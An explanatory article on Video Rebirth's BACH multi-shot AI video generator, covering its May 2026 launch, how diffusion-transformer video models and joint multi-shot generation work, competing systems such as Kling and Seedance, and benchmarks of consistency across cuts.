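# BACH, Video Rebirth's Multi-Shot AI Video Engine

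## The launch, the founder and how AI video generation works

BACH is an AI system that produces short films with several shots, which are the continuous stretches of film between cuts. The Singapore company Video Rebirth opened it to the public on 7 May 2026 through the website bach.art. A user uploads photographs of the people and pictures of the locations to include, and describes the sequence of shots in words. The system's Montage feature turns these into one film of up to 30 seconds, with the cuts already in place. In its launch press release, Video Rebirth (2026) also promised 1080p resolution, with sound effects, voiceover and background music produced in the same step.

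The headline of that release advertised a rank of sixth in the world on Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The rank was real, but it applied only to a trial version, BACH 1.0 Preview, in the ranking for silent videos generated from text. PixVerse's *BACH AI Video Generator*, a blog post from a competing video company, reported the same rank for the preview on 9 May, two days after the launch.

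### Wei Liu and the road to the launch

Video Rebirth's co-founder and chief executive, Wei Liu, comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. *Through the PRISM* (Wu, Po and colleagues, 2026), a research paper he co-wrote, includes a biography of him. He earned his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at Columbia University, where his thesis won a jury award in 2013, and worked as a research scientist at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. From 2016 to 2024 he worked at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, as a Distinguished Scientist, where he directed computer vision at Tencent AI Lab and multimodal AI (models that combine text, images and other kinds of data) at the Tencent Data Platform.

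The biography also names Liu as a core co-founder and the chief AI scientist of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of generative models. Bloomberg's *AI veteran from Tencent snags funds for year-old rival to OpenAI's Sora* (5 November 2025) credits him with overseeing development of Tencent's flagship AI model.

Liu founded Video Rebirth in October 2024, according to Bloomberg. The EMIS company database entry *Video Rebirth Pte. Ltd. (Singapore)* lists only a year, 2024, for the formation of the legal entity.

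On 5 November 2025, Video Rebirth (2025) announced a funding round and said in the same press release that it planned to release version 1.0 that December. The company was already calling its series of models "Bach". Liu told Bloomberg that he and two colleagues had trained the first version in three months. The preview entered the Artificial Analysis ranking around the start of May 2026, and the public launch followed on 7 May, five months later than first announced. In its May press release, the company did not mention the December plan or explain the gap.

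### How a text-to-video model works

Video Rebirth has not published BACH's design, but it is probably similar to those of other current video generators. The company calls the architecture a Dual Diffusion Transformer, and diffusion transformers are standard in such generators. Liu also told Bloomberg that his model builds on popular industry techniques, with some modifications to make objects behave more as they do in the physical world. The published designs of other models therefore give a reasonable first picture of how BACH works, though not of the modifications.

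Suppose a user enters the prompt "a woman in a red coat opens a blue door" and wants a clip of about five seconds. Wan2.1, an openly available video model that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, generates 81 frames of 832 by 480 pixels, at 16 frames a second. That is about 32 million pixels, each with three colour values, so the clip consists of about 97 million numbers.

**Compression into latents.** Most of those numbers repeat one another. The wall beside the blue door looks nearly the same in frame 40 as in frame 39. *REDUCIO* (2025) states that videos contain far more of this redundancy than single images do. Developers exploit it by training two neural networks together. An encoder compresses a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder rebuilds the video from it. The generator does nearly all its work on the latent.

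The amount of compression varies from model to model. In *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a grid of 8 by 12 latent cells represents an area of 128 by 192 pixels, so each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel square. A cell holds 64 numbers in place of the square's 768 colour values, a twelvefold reduction within a single frame. *Ultra Flash* (2026) compresses less in space, by 8 to 1 in both height and width, but also compresses by 4 to 1 in time. At those ratios, the clip of the woman shrinks to a grid of 104 by 60 cells with about 20 steps in time, or roughly 125,000 cells in place of 32 million pixels. The REDUCIO design compresses further by keeping one ordinary image as a record of how things look and encoding little besides the motion. It produces a sixty-fourth as many latents as a common image encoder would.

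**Learning to remove noise.** During training, developers take a real video, encode it, and mix its latent with random numbers. Wu and colleagues write the mixture as

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

where z₀ is the clean latent, ε is random noise from a normal distribution, and t is the noise level, running from 0 (clean) to a maximum T. The coefficients αₜ and σₜ set the proportions. At t = 0 the mixture is all video, and as t rises the share of noise grows. In one common scheme, flow matching, the proportions change in a straight line, so that halfway along the latent is half video and half noise.

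The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the text that describes the video. It estimates the noise, or the "velocity", which in flow matching is the difference between the noise and the clean latent. Training adjusts the network over a huge number of examples until its estimates are close to the true values.

Suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway between video and noise, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2. The true velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the network estimates it correctly, a program can move the number one fiftieth of the full path from noise to video by subtracting a fiftieth of −1.2, which raises it from 0.2 to 0.224. Twenty-five such steps bring it back to 0.8.

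When a user types the prompt about the woman and the door, there is no clean video to recover, so the program fills all 125,000 cells with random numbers and runs the same procedure from the noisy end. At first, many different clips would fit the noise and the prompt equally well, so the network's estimate resembles a blurred average of them. A small step toward that estimate rules some of them out and makes the next estimate a little more definite, which is why the procedure has to be repeated. Wu and colleagues followed generation as far as the fiftieth step and also tested a faster version of Wan2.1 that calls the network only four times. Developers have to train models for such shortcuts, because quality tends to collapse when an ordinary model takes very few steps.

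A good part of what makes one clip better than another can be detected from the latent early in generation, when a human viewer would still see static. Wu and colleagues attached a small scoring network to a frozen copy of Wan2.1 and trained it to predict from noisy latents which of two videos people would prefer. On one benchmark, excluding ties, it picked the preferred video 60 percent of the time at the highest noise level they tested and 70 percent at a slightly lower level, compared with 74 percent on clean latents and about 50 percent for guessing. Starting several candidates and dropping the weaker ones early therefore saves most of the computing time.

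**Tokens and attention.** The network that makes these estimates is a transformer, the type also used in chatbots. It processes the latent as a long sequence of tokens, each a small patch of the grid. If each token covers two by two cells, a common choice, the clip of the woman comes to about 31,000 tokens.

Attention is the operation that connects them. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of token i with the key k of every token j and turns the results into weights,

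wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so that the weights for token i add up to 1. The token's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. A patch of red sleeve late in the clip can in this way take most of its information from patches of the same sleeve in earlier frames, and keep its colour. The network repeats the operation in block after block, with further processing in between.

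*ShotAdapter* (2025) points out that diffusion models of this kind process the entire video as one input instead of handling each frame independently. The frames don't have to come in order. The first and last take shape together, and each can influence the other at every step. This is a large part of why a coat looks the same throughout a five-second clip.

Attention compares every token's query with every token's key, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. Ghafoorian and Habibian's *ReHyAt* describes this quadratic growth as a severe limit on longer videos. The five-second clip needs close to a billion comparisons each time the network applies attention to all its tokens. A 30-second film at 1080p, with the same frame rate and compression, would run to nearly a million tokens and need almost a thousand times as many comparisons. Any system that offers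 such films must compress the video more, restrict which tokens are compared, generate in stages or spend a great deal on computing. Video Rebirth has not disclosed which of these BACH does.

A text encoder, which is a language model, turns a prompt such as "a woman in a red coat opens a blue door" into a series of text tokens. Some video models put these in one sequence with the video tokens, while others link the video tokens to the text in a separate attention step. Either way, the model can use the tokens for "red" and "coat" when it processes a patch in the middle of the frame.

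On its own, this process often produces a clip that follows the prompt only loosely. Most systems strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the velocity once with the prompt and once without it. The program multiplies the difference by a number called the guidance scale and adds the result to the estimate made without the prompt. If the velocity is −0.9 without the prompt and −1.2 with it, a guidance scale of 3 gives −0.9 + 3 × (−0.3) = −1.8. A higher scale makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but beyond some point it also makes the clip look harsh and unnatural.

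A text prompt cannot specify exactly what the woman who opens the door looks like, so the user supplies a reference image, a picture that fixes how a person, object or place should look. *MultiShotMaster* (2026) describes one way to use such images. The encoder turns each reference picture, whether of a subject or a background, into its own latents, which join the video's latents in one sequence. Through attention, the patches of the woman's face can then use information from the photograph at every step of noise removal. Users of that system can also add boxes to specify where a reference should appear in each frame.

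*SkyReels-V4* (SkyReels Team, 2026) describes a model that accepts a wider range of inputs: text, images, video clips, masks and audio references. One branch of its transformer produces the video and a second produces matching sound. BACH's inputs, photographs of people and places with a written list of shots, would fit designs like these, but that does not establish how Video Rebirth built BACH.

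**Decoding into frames.** After the last step, the program has a clean latent of 104 by 60 cells, with about 20 positions in time. The decoder expands it into pictures, which in Ultra Flash takes three stages. Each stage doubles the height and width, and two of the three also double the number of frames, which gives the factors of 8 in height, 8 in width and 4 in time. The result is the 81 full-size frames in which the woman opens the door. Fine detail depends on the decoder as well as the transformer, because the decoder has to fill in texture that the latent stores only in condensed form.

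### What Video Rebirth has disclosed

Developers who want outsiders to understand a model usually publish a technical report on its design and training, or a shorter model card covering its data, tests, intended uses and limits. Searches of preprint archives and the wider web found neither for BACH. They could have missed a document published only on the company's own websites, but no other account of BACH mentions one.

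Little other information is available, and most of it comes from Video Rebirth's promotional press release of 7 May 2026. The Indonesian news site Tirto published the release with a notice that it took no part in preparing the text and is not responsible for the content. In the release, the company credits a component called Physics-Native Attention with consistent characters and realistic motion, and another called the Dual Diffusion Transformer with following camera and lighting directions. The release does not include a parameter count, a compression ratio, a description of the training data or results from the company's own tests.

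In the November 2025 release, Video Rebirth mentioned "a curated data strategy" without describing it. Liu told Bloomberg that his team avoids training on short-video content to keep quality high. An outsider could not use these statements to reproduce the model or judge how far it departs from the standard method.

PixVerse, a competitor, reached a similar verdict. In its post, it treats the 30-second limit as Video Rebirth's claim and the Artificial Analysis rank as independently visible. It lists pricing, API details, reliability in real productions and rights handling as unclear. PixVerse has an interest in emphasizing such gaps, but the launch release does leave these points open.

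Liu and his Video Rebirth colleague Mengyang Liu wrote *Through the PRISM* with researchers at two Hong Kong universities. The paper explains its method in full, down to the learning rate. The method could in principle help a commercial generator pick its best attempt with little computation. But the experiments ran on CogVideoX and Wan2.1, two models with public designs, and the paper reports no results for BACH. The company's announcements remain the main source on BACH itself, and any statement about it attributed to Video Rebirth below rests on them.

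## How several shots are generated as one film

BACH's Montage feature turns reference images and a list of shots into one film in a single step, according to Video Rebirth. The launch release does not specify a limit on the number of images or shots. It also does not specify whether users can set the length of each shot or redo one shot without regenerating the whole film.

For a three-shot film of the woman in the red coat who opens a blue door, the list of shots might be a wide view of the street as she walks up to the door, a close-up of her hand on the handle, and a view from inside the house as she comes in. Nearly every pixel changes at a cut, but the sleeve in the close-up has to belong to the same coat, and the woman who enters the house has to have the same face she had in the street. Methods differ in how they carry this information from one shot to the next and in the mistakes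 they typically make.

### Making the shots separately

The simplest method, clip chaining, uses an image-to-video model, which animates a picture the user supplies. The user generates one clip, then submits its last frame as the starting picture for the next. The two clips share only this frame and the text prompt. If the street clip ends with the woman's back to the camera, the frame doesn't show her face, so the model generates a new one in the next clip. Chaining is also better for extending a shot than for cutting to a new angle, because each clip starts from the exact view where the last one ended.

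Small faults also add up. A slight blur or colour shift in the last frame of one clip becomes part of the input for the next, which adds faults of its own. *HoloCine* (2025), a paper on multi-shot generation from researchers at four universities and the Chinese company Ant Group, describes this build-up as a common problem of methods that generate video piece by piece. Faces and background details slowly drift from how they looked at the start.

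Scene extension gives the model a stretch of the earlier video instead of a single frame, so the input includes the speed and direction of movement and often several views of each person. Errors still build up. In *Long Context Tuning for Video Generation*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to slow this by adding noise to earlier shots before feeding them back into a model that generated shots one after another. With clean input, quality fell rapidly over successive shots. On a scale from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise), the earlier shots still supplied most of their detail at 500, but only their overall structure at 900. The researchers chose values between 100 and 500 as a compromise, because noise that hides the faults also hides some of the detail that should stay the same.

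Extension also tends to favour recent footage. If the woman returns after several shots away, the last few seconds of video don't show her. To deal with this, Guo and colleagues have the user first generate key shots of the characters and places, then pick the relevant ones as input for each new shot. Other systems partly automate the choice. According to the overview in *CineDance* (2026), they store features of earlier shots in a memory and use them to guide later ones.

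Keyframe methods work more like a storyboard. An image model first makes one still for each shot, using techniques that keep people and places looking alike across the stills. An image-to-video model then animates each still separately. This allows real cuts because each shot starts from its own image, and the stills help keep characters and settings consistent between shots.

This method is weak on anything the stills do not show. If a man walks into the street shot halfway through, he is not in the still, so the video model generates his face without a reference, and he may look like someone else when he reappears inside the house. Guo and colleagues call this the "reappearance" issue. Nothing links movement across the cut either, so the woman may hurry in one shot and stroll in the next.

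A related approach skips the stills and generates each shot separately from the same pictures of people and places. Montage's inputs would suit this approach well. Guo and colleagues point out that such pictures do not determine lighting or colour tone, so either can change from shot to shot. When they tried VideoStudio, a system of this type, the characters' poses also stayed close to those in the reference pictures.

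They compared their own model, which generates the shots together, with VideoStudio and two keyframe pipelines. Participants ranked the results, with instructions to prioritize consistency between shots over looks. The joint model averaged 3.79 out of 4, the better keyframe pipeline 2.50, VideoStudio 2.14 and the other keyframe pipeline 1.57. On an automatic measure of image quality, however, the better keyframe pipeline scored 74.0 and the joint model 67.4.

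*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger comparison of 14 video generators, found the same split. VideoGen-of-Thought, which makes each shot separately from keyframes, came second on both measures of image quality but last on keeping objects, clothing and backgrounds the same across shots.

### Generating all the shots together

Joint generation puts the latents of all the shots into one long sequence and removes the noise from them together. Attention then works across cuts as it does within a shot. At every step, a patch of sleeve in the close-up can use information from the coat in the street shot, and vice versa, so the woman's appearance doesn't depend on any single frame.

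An ordinary video model cannot generate several shots as one film without further training. HoloCine reports that the unmodified model Wan2.2, when given a full list of shots, produced a single static shot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Developers usually split their videos at every cut and train on the pieces, so the training data contains hardly any cuts. Tencent also removed clips that contained transitions when preparing the data for its open model HunyuanVideo 1.5.

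Guo and colleagues therefore built a new training set of about 500,000 scenes, averaging five shots each, from films, documentaries and other public sources. A language model wrote a general description of each scene, covering the characters, setting and story, and a separate description of each shot. The researchers added about a million single takes, divided into segments, and continued training an existing single-shot model with three billion parameters. The resulting model could process up to nine shots together. The training took 135,000 steps on 128 Nvidia H800 processors, with a maximum frame area of 480 by 480 pixels.

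Guo and colleagues added no parameters to the model but changed how it handled positions and noise. A transformer needs coordinates to locate each token. If nine shots follow one another in the sequence without further marking, the network cannot determine which tokens belong to which shot. Guo and colleagues therefore gave each shot, together with its text, a separate block of coordinates. Within each block, text and video kept the same relative positions as in the original model, so the network could reuse what it had learned from single shots.

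During training, a whole video normally has one noise level, but Guo and colleagues drew a separate level for each shot. One shot could be almost clean while its neighbours were mostly noise, and the network learned to take the look of people and places from the cleaner shots. After training, a user can set all levels equal to generate the whole scene together, or keep a finished shot nearly clean and generate a new one to match it.

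During training, the researchers also replaced some shots with a single frame, so the model can take a still picture in place of a shot. When they gave it one picture of a person and one of a place, it combined the two in a new video, although they had never trained it for that task. A feature with Montage's inputs could work this way.

Full attention over all shots has two drawbacks. It is expensive, and the instructions for one shot can get lost among those for all the others. *HoloCine* deals with each in turn. Each shot's video tokens can use only the general description and the text for their own shot:

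Attention(Qᵢ, [KV_global, KVᵢ])

Here Qᵢ stands for the queries of shot i, and the KV terms are the keys and values of the two pieces of text. The close-up of the woman's hand therefore never draws directly on the words about the street. The abrupt change of text between two shots also helps the model place a sharp cut there.

To save computation, the researchers also limited which video tokens attend to one another. Tokens within a shot all attend to one another, which keeps movement smooth. They receive only a summary of the other shots, such as the tokens of each shot's first frame. The researchers reasoned that a face or a room can stay the same without being compared in every frame of every shot.

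The team adapted the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 using 400,000 samples of 5, 15 or 60 seconds, with up to 13 shots each, and tested it on 100 prompts. For accuracy in the number and timing of cuts, HoloCine scored 0.98 out of 1, against 0.48 for unmodified Wan2.2 and 0.54 for CineTrans, an earlier joint method. The gain in consistency was far smaller, with a score of 0.751 against 0.736 for a keyframe pipeline.

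That second gap is hard to interpret, because a small difference in the consistency score can accompany a very visible difference on screen. In another experiment, the team removed the summaries from a smaller version of the model, leaving no link between shots. The score fell only from 0.723 to 0.676, but in the example they published, an old man's appearance changed drastically from shot to shot. Full attention also scored 0.723, so the summaries seem to have preserved nearly all of its benefit.

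A characteristic mistake of joint generation is that objects return to an earlier state, because attention across shots tends to keep things the same even when the story requires a change. In one HoloCine example, the first shot shows an empty glass, the second shows water pouring into it, and the third shows the glass empty again. In the film about the woman, the door might be shut again after she has walked through it.

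Some newer models fall between joint generation and extension. *CausalCine* (2026) criticizes joint methods for having to generate all the shots together, which rules out changes along the way. Its model produces shots in order, so a user can add a new instruction without recomputing the earlier part. Guo and colleagues trained a similar version of their model, in which each shot can draw on earlier shots but not later ones. The program can then store the keys and values of finished shots and reuse them. With this change, measured image quality fell from 57.7 to 50.3, while the match with the text improved slightly.

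Video Rebirth has not disclosed which joint method Montage uses, or confirmed that it uses one at all. Users receive a single file either way, so they cannot tell whether the model generated the shots together or a program made stills and clips separately and joined them. The company also has not explained how its Physics-Native Attention handles a cut. Its larger competitors are not much more open. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as undisclosed, apart from the company's description of it as "sparse".

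### What length costs

The cost of attention shows why a 30-second limit is a real technical matter. For HunyuanVideo 1.5, Tencent reports compression of 16 to 1 in both height and width, and 4 to 1 in time. A 1080p frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which comes to 8,100 latent positions. Thirty seconds at 30 frames a second make 900 frames, or 225 steps in time after compression. The totals are:

- 30 seconds: 8,100 × 225 ≈ 1.8 million positions
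- 5 seconds: 8,100 × 37.5 ≈ 0.3 million positions

The longer film has six times as many positions, so full attention compares 36 times as many pairs, about 3.3 trillion instead of 92 billion. The time taken by the network's other operations grows only in proportion to length, so the total computing time is somewhat less than 36 times as long.

Six separate five-second clips would need only six times as many comparisons as one clip. The extra cost of joint generation comes entirely from the links between shots, which is why HoloCine thins them out. For N shots with L positions each, and summaries of S positions per shot, the two designs need roughly

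full attention: (N × L)²
HoloCine: N × (L² + L × N × S)

With six five-second shots and a summary of one latent frame, or 8,100 positions, the second formula gives about 0.64 trillion comparisons. That is seven times as many as for a single clip, instead of 36 times.

Lower resolution also saves a lot of computation. At the same compression and frame rate, a 30-second film in 1080p has about 2.6 times as many positions as one of HoloCine's 60-second videos, which are 832 by 480 pixels. Many systems generate a small picture and enlarge it afterwards, but Video Rebirth states that BACH's 1080p output is "not upscaled", which would rule out that saving. The calculation is only an illustration, because BACH's compression and attention pattern are unknown.

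### The claim about existing tools

In its launch release, Video Rebirth named "clip chaining, scene extension" as the current approaches. It said creators had to generate segments separately, check consistency by hand and assemble the film in other software, and that Montage replaced all of that. Many people did work this way in May 2026, but at least two major competitors had already been producing cuts within a single generated clip for three months.

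One was Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026), published on 6 February, describes one mode in which the model plans the cuts and another in which the user sets the content and length of each shot. A clip can last 3 to 15 seconds. Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 15s Video* gives a maximum of six user-defined shots. Users can upload two to four pictures of a character or object, or a video of it, to keep its appearance consistent. The model also generates speech in five languages.

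The other was Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released in China in early February. According to the company's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), it generates 4 to 15 seconds of video with several shots and matching sound, and accepts pictures, video clips and audio clips as references. Cuts within a clip predate both models. In a comparison the HoloCine team published in October 2025, OpenAI's Sora 2 moved from a medium shot to a close-up as the prompt required, while Vidu and Kling 2.5 Turbo each returned one continuous shot.

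BACH's main advantage at launch was length. Its 30-second videos were twice as long as those Kling 3.0 or Seedance 2.0 could generate in one pass. It also offered a higher resolution than Seedance 2.0, which was limited to 720p, but Kling 3.0 already offered 1080p. In June 2026, Forbes reported a new limit of 45 seconds for BACH.

The competitors soon caught up with the original figure. ByteDance announced Seedance 2.5 in June (The Next Web, *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*) and launched it on 31 July, twelve weeks after BACH. The launch post, ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), gives a limit of 30 seconds per generation and states that users can extend a film several times, to a length of minutes. Kling 4.0 followed in September. Morphic, which offers the model on its platform, lists clips of up to 30 seconds at up to 4K.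 Adobe, which also offers it, advertises it for multi-shot videos.

| System | Date (2026) | Longest single generation | Reference inputs | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACH | 7 May | 30 seconds at launch; 45 seconds in June, according to Forbes | Photos of people and images of locations; no published limit | Effects, voiceover and music |
| Kling 3.0 | February | 15 seconds | Starting picture, plus characters or objects built from 2–4 images or a video | Speech and other sound |
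| Seedance 2.0 | February | 15 seconds | 9 images, 3 video clips, 3 audio clips | Speech, effects and music |
| Seedance 2.5 | 31 July | 30 seconds | 30 images, 10 video clips, 10 audio clips | Generated with the picture |
| Kling 4.0 | 27 September | 30 seconds | 15 references, including images, video and voice; 10 keyframes | Voices, with optional voice references |

These limits come from the sellers, except for the Forbes figure and Morphic's account of Kling 4.0. They indicate what a user can request, not how often the result stays consistent across several cuts, which researchers have only recently begun to measure in detail.

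### Measuring continuity across cuts

Huang and colleagues published one of the most detailed tests in November 2026. They wrote 300 scripts containing 822 shots. Each script lists the places, people and objects, and describes every shot's content, timing, camera position and type of transition to the next shot. Fourteen systems produced 3,950 videos from these scripts. Software then located the cuts in each video and compared the shots on either side.

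The software finds every face in each shot, and an AI model that can interpret images picks out the right person. A face-recognition network converts each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine, a·b/(|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The image model rates clothing, objects and body shape from 1 to 5. It also rates backgrounds on this scale, but only for shots that the script sets in the same place, and it ignores changes due to lighting or a new camera angle.

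Obedience to the shot list is easier to check. The software counts the cuts and measures in seconds how far each one falls from the requested time. Extra and missing shots both lower the score. These are the results for seven of the systems, on scripts of four or eight seconds and a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Cut timing | People and objects | Background | Faces | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
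| Seedance 2.0 | 70.0 | 94.1 | 86.1 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| MiniMax H3 | 59.8 | 93.1 | 88.6 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| Kling 3.0 | 82.4 | 92.0 | 85.8 | 58.6 | 74.3 |
| HoloCine | 74.9 | 90.8 | 73.8 | 54.2 | 67.8 |
| MultiShotMaster | 87.0 | 86.1 | 73.3 | 40.5 | 66.8 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought | 69.3 | 47.4 | 41.6 | 48.1 | 60.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 35.1 | 92.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 58.5 |

Faces are harder to preserve than coats and props. Every system in the table except VideoGen-of-Thought scores lower on faces than on people and objects in general, usually by a wide margin. MultiShotMaster, which receives the length of each shot as an input, places its cuts most accurately but preserves faces worst.

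The consistency scores in Wan2.2's row look excellent, but they cover only videos with at least two shots to compare. For people and objects, that was 43.5 percent of the relevant videos. In the rest, Wan2.2 did not make the requested cut. Huang and colleagues therefore report the share of videos they could score separately from the scores themselves, and they criticize benchmarks that multiply the two into one number. By that method, Google's Veo 3.1 and MultiShotMaster would tie on backgrounds at about 73, although Veo more often leaves out a shot and MultiShotMaster more often changes the room.

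Weaker systems tend to cut only when the story moves to a new location, so they are likely to miss a cut from the woman at the door to her hand on the handle. For six of the 14 systems, the share of requested cuts that appeared was 13 to 47 percentage points lower when all the shots took place in one location. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 showed no significant gap. The researchers then rewrote 24 single-location scripts so that the second shot moved to a new place, and ran them on three of the systems. The change added a cut or other transition in 32 cases and removed one in 3 cases.

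Even systems that cut in the right place often produce the wrong type of transition. When a script specified a dissolve, in which one picture fades into the next, systems produced a hard cut 46 percent of the time and a dissolve only 28.5 percent of the time. Kling 3.0 produced the right number of shots in 95 percent of its videos but used hard cuts for more than 90 percent of the requested gradual transitions.

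Across the 14 systems, the aesthetic score was almost unrelated to the overall score, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

To check the automatic scores, three annotators compared 540 pairs of videos and chose the better one overall. The resulting ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark's. For single videos, agreement was 0.82 for cut timing and 0.63 for faces, but only 0.46 for people and objects and 0.39 for backgrounds. The benchmark is therefore better at ranking systems than at judging whether a single film keeps its setting consistent.

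A story can be inconsistent even when a character's face matches perfectly from shot to shot. In *PersonaShot*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such inconsistencies in 1,000 sequences averaging 5.3 shots. They measured, for example, whether objects stay as the previous shot left them and whether a character's emotions develop plausibly. They also checked the 180-degree rule of film editing, which keeps the camera on one side of the action so that people do not suddenly face the other way.

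ByteDance's Seedance had the highest overall score, 0.793 out of 1. It scored 0.93 on the state of objects but only 0.62 on emotional development. HoloCine scored 0.86 and 0.34 on the same two measures. ShotStream had the highest visual quality, 0.994, but one of the lowest overall scores, 0.601. Describing every shot instead of giving one general prompt also helped slightly, raising Seedance's overall score from 0.766 to 0.793, which supports Montage's request for a list of shots. Wang and colleagues checked their automatic judges against experts on only 25 sequences, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 across the three groups of measures.

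For a 30-second film, the effect of a longer shot list matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose models with built-in multi-shot generation, such as Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, delivered the right number of shots in 81 percent of videos for the simplest scripts, but in only 60 percent as the scripts grew. The models increasingly added unrequested shots. *CAST-Bench* (2026), which tests picture and sound together, compared Seedance 2.0, Wan2.7 and Kling 3.0 on prompts with one to nine shots. All three models' scores dropped most between one shot and two, then rose and fell without a steady decline. The two findings are compatible, since a model can add an unwanted shot without making the film look or sound worse.

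A brief search found no independent test of BACH's 30-second films. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included BACH in their comparisons, and the Artificial Analysis ranking covers silent clips made from text, without the photographs that Montage uses. Running BACH through *MSBench* would be only a partial test, because the benchmark's scripts contain no reference pictures and end at 15 seconds, half the length that Video Rebirth advertised at launch.

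## How BACH is said to keep characters and motion consistent

In its launch release, Video Rebirth attributes BACH's consistent characters to a component called Physics-Native Attention (PNA). The company claims that PNA builds a character's identity "from the physics up", using bone structure, skin tone, proportions and the muscle movements behind facial expressions. It says most competitors aim only for visual similarity between shots, while BACH delivers "locked identity".

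Video Rebirth also promises that a director can choose a different emotion for each shot. In its example, a character is calm in one shot, angry after a confrontation in the next and crying quietly in the last. The company claims control over details as small as the tension in a furrowed brow. Changing a character's emotion makes it harder to preserve their identity, because anger and crying change the shape of the face.

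Video Rebirth described PNA differently in earlier announcements. In November 2025, it credited PNA and the company's choice of training data with realistic light, shadow and object interaction, and did not mention faces. In a funding release the following March, Video Rebirth (2026) credited PNA only with "consistency". In the same release, Keith Noh, head of Hyundai Motor Group's investment arm ZER01NE, praised the company's "physically consistent environments" but did not mention PNA. By May, the company was describing PNA mainly in terms of faces and crediting realistic lighting to its other named component, the Dual Diffusion Transformer.

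These descriptions do not contradict one another, but they call for different tests. Comparing a face across cuts reveals nothing about shadows or collisions.

### Likeness, plausible motion and physical law

The launch release conflates three properties that a video can have independently. A video preserves likeness if a person looks like the same person throughout. Its motion is plausible if viewers accept it as natural. It obeys physical law if events follow from the forces and materials in the scene.

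Suppose the woman in the red coat drops a cup. A real cup falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, then 15, 25 and 34 centimetres in the next three. A model might instead move it down a steady 20 centimetres every tenth of a second. The cup would keep its shape and colour and move smoothly, but it would not speed up as a falling object does. *PhysCorr* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a similar error in a generated video, where falling pieces of meat moved at constant speed. In another example from the paper, a knife cuts into meat and leaves no mark.

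Motion can look natural and still be wrong for the scene. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) shows a video in which oil pours downward as it would on Earth, although the prompt called for microgravity, where the oil should float as a blob.

The opposite failure is also possible. The woman walks through the blue door with a natural stride and her coat swings correctly, but after the cut she has a different face. The motion within each shot is physically plausible, but her likeness changes between shots.

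Video Rebirth also promises consistent characters in anime and pop-art styles, where a face may have no realistic bone structure to preserve.

### Why attention does not enforce these properties

Attention weighs patches only by how well their queries and keys match, and no quantity in the calculation represents a skull, a mass or a force. The network learns that certain patches of sleeve belong together, and that falling objects tend to speed up, because these patterns help it predict the training videos. It has fewer learned patterns to use when a prompt combines things that rarely appeared together in those videos, such as cooking oil and microgravity.

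The usual training objective also gives small objects little weight, because it averages the error over the whole latent. For the five-second clip described earlier, the latent has about 125,000 cells. A cup that covers three by three cells at each of 20 time steps accounts for 180 of them, or 0.14 percent, so the model can get the cup's path badly wrong with almost no effect on the average.

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) attributes these violations partly to flaws in attention. It analyses Wan2.1, including how the model encodes token positions, and uses the results to modify the architecture.

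Video models do pick up some information about physics without being given equations. Tang and colleagues took videos that human raters had labelled as physically sensible or not, added noise and ran them through CogVideoX-2B, an open video model. They trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's internal features and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a sensible video higher than a faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CogVideoX-2B's own videos, the best result was 0.638, compared with 0.537 for a classifier that used only the noisy latents.

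In a related result, Meta's *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that speed and acceleration can be read from the early layers of large video encoders, which analyse videos instead of generating them. A network can therefore contain information about physics and still generate a video that violates it. An AUC of 0.638 is also a weak signal, far from a rule the model could apply reliably.

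### Keeping a face the same

The most direct way to preserve a face is to give the model more information about it. MultiShotMaster does this by adding the latents of a reference photograph to the video's sequence. But the photograph also records one expression, one pose and one kind of lighting, and the model may copy those along with the face. This is a problem for a director who wants the same woman to be calm, then angry, then in tears.

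Many systems therefore add features from a face-recognition network, whose list of numbers for a person depends much less on expression and pose than a photograph does. A small additional network turns the list into tokens, and the video tokens attend to these separately from the text:

output = Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ · Attention(Q, K_face, V_face)

The number λ sets the strength of the face information. Setting it too low weakens the likeness, while too high a value can make the face stiff and less closely matched to the prompt. Recognition features also record skin tone poorly, because a good face-recognition network has to identify the same person under different lighting. A system that needs accurate skin tone would have to take it from the photograph itself.

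A parametric face model comes closer to Video Rebirth's description. It represents the surface of a face as an average shape plus two sets of adjustments:

S = S_average + Aα + Bβ

The numbers in α describe the person's permanent features, such as the width of the jaw, and those in β describe the current expression. A contains the typical ways faces differ from one another, and B contains the typical ways they change with expression. A program could estimate α once from the reference photographs, keep it fixed for the whole film and use a new β for each shot. This would produce the same face with a different emotion in every shot, as promised in the launch release.

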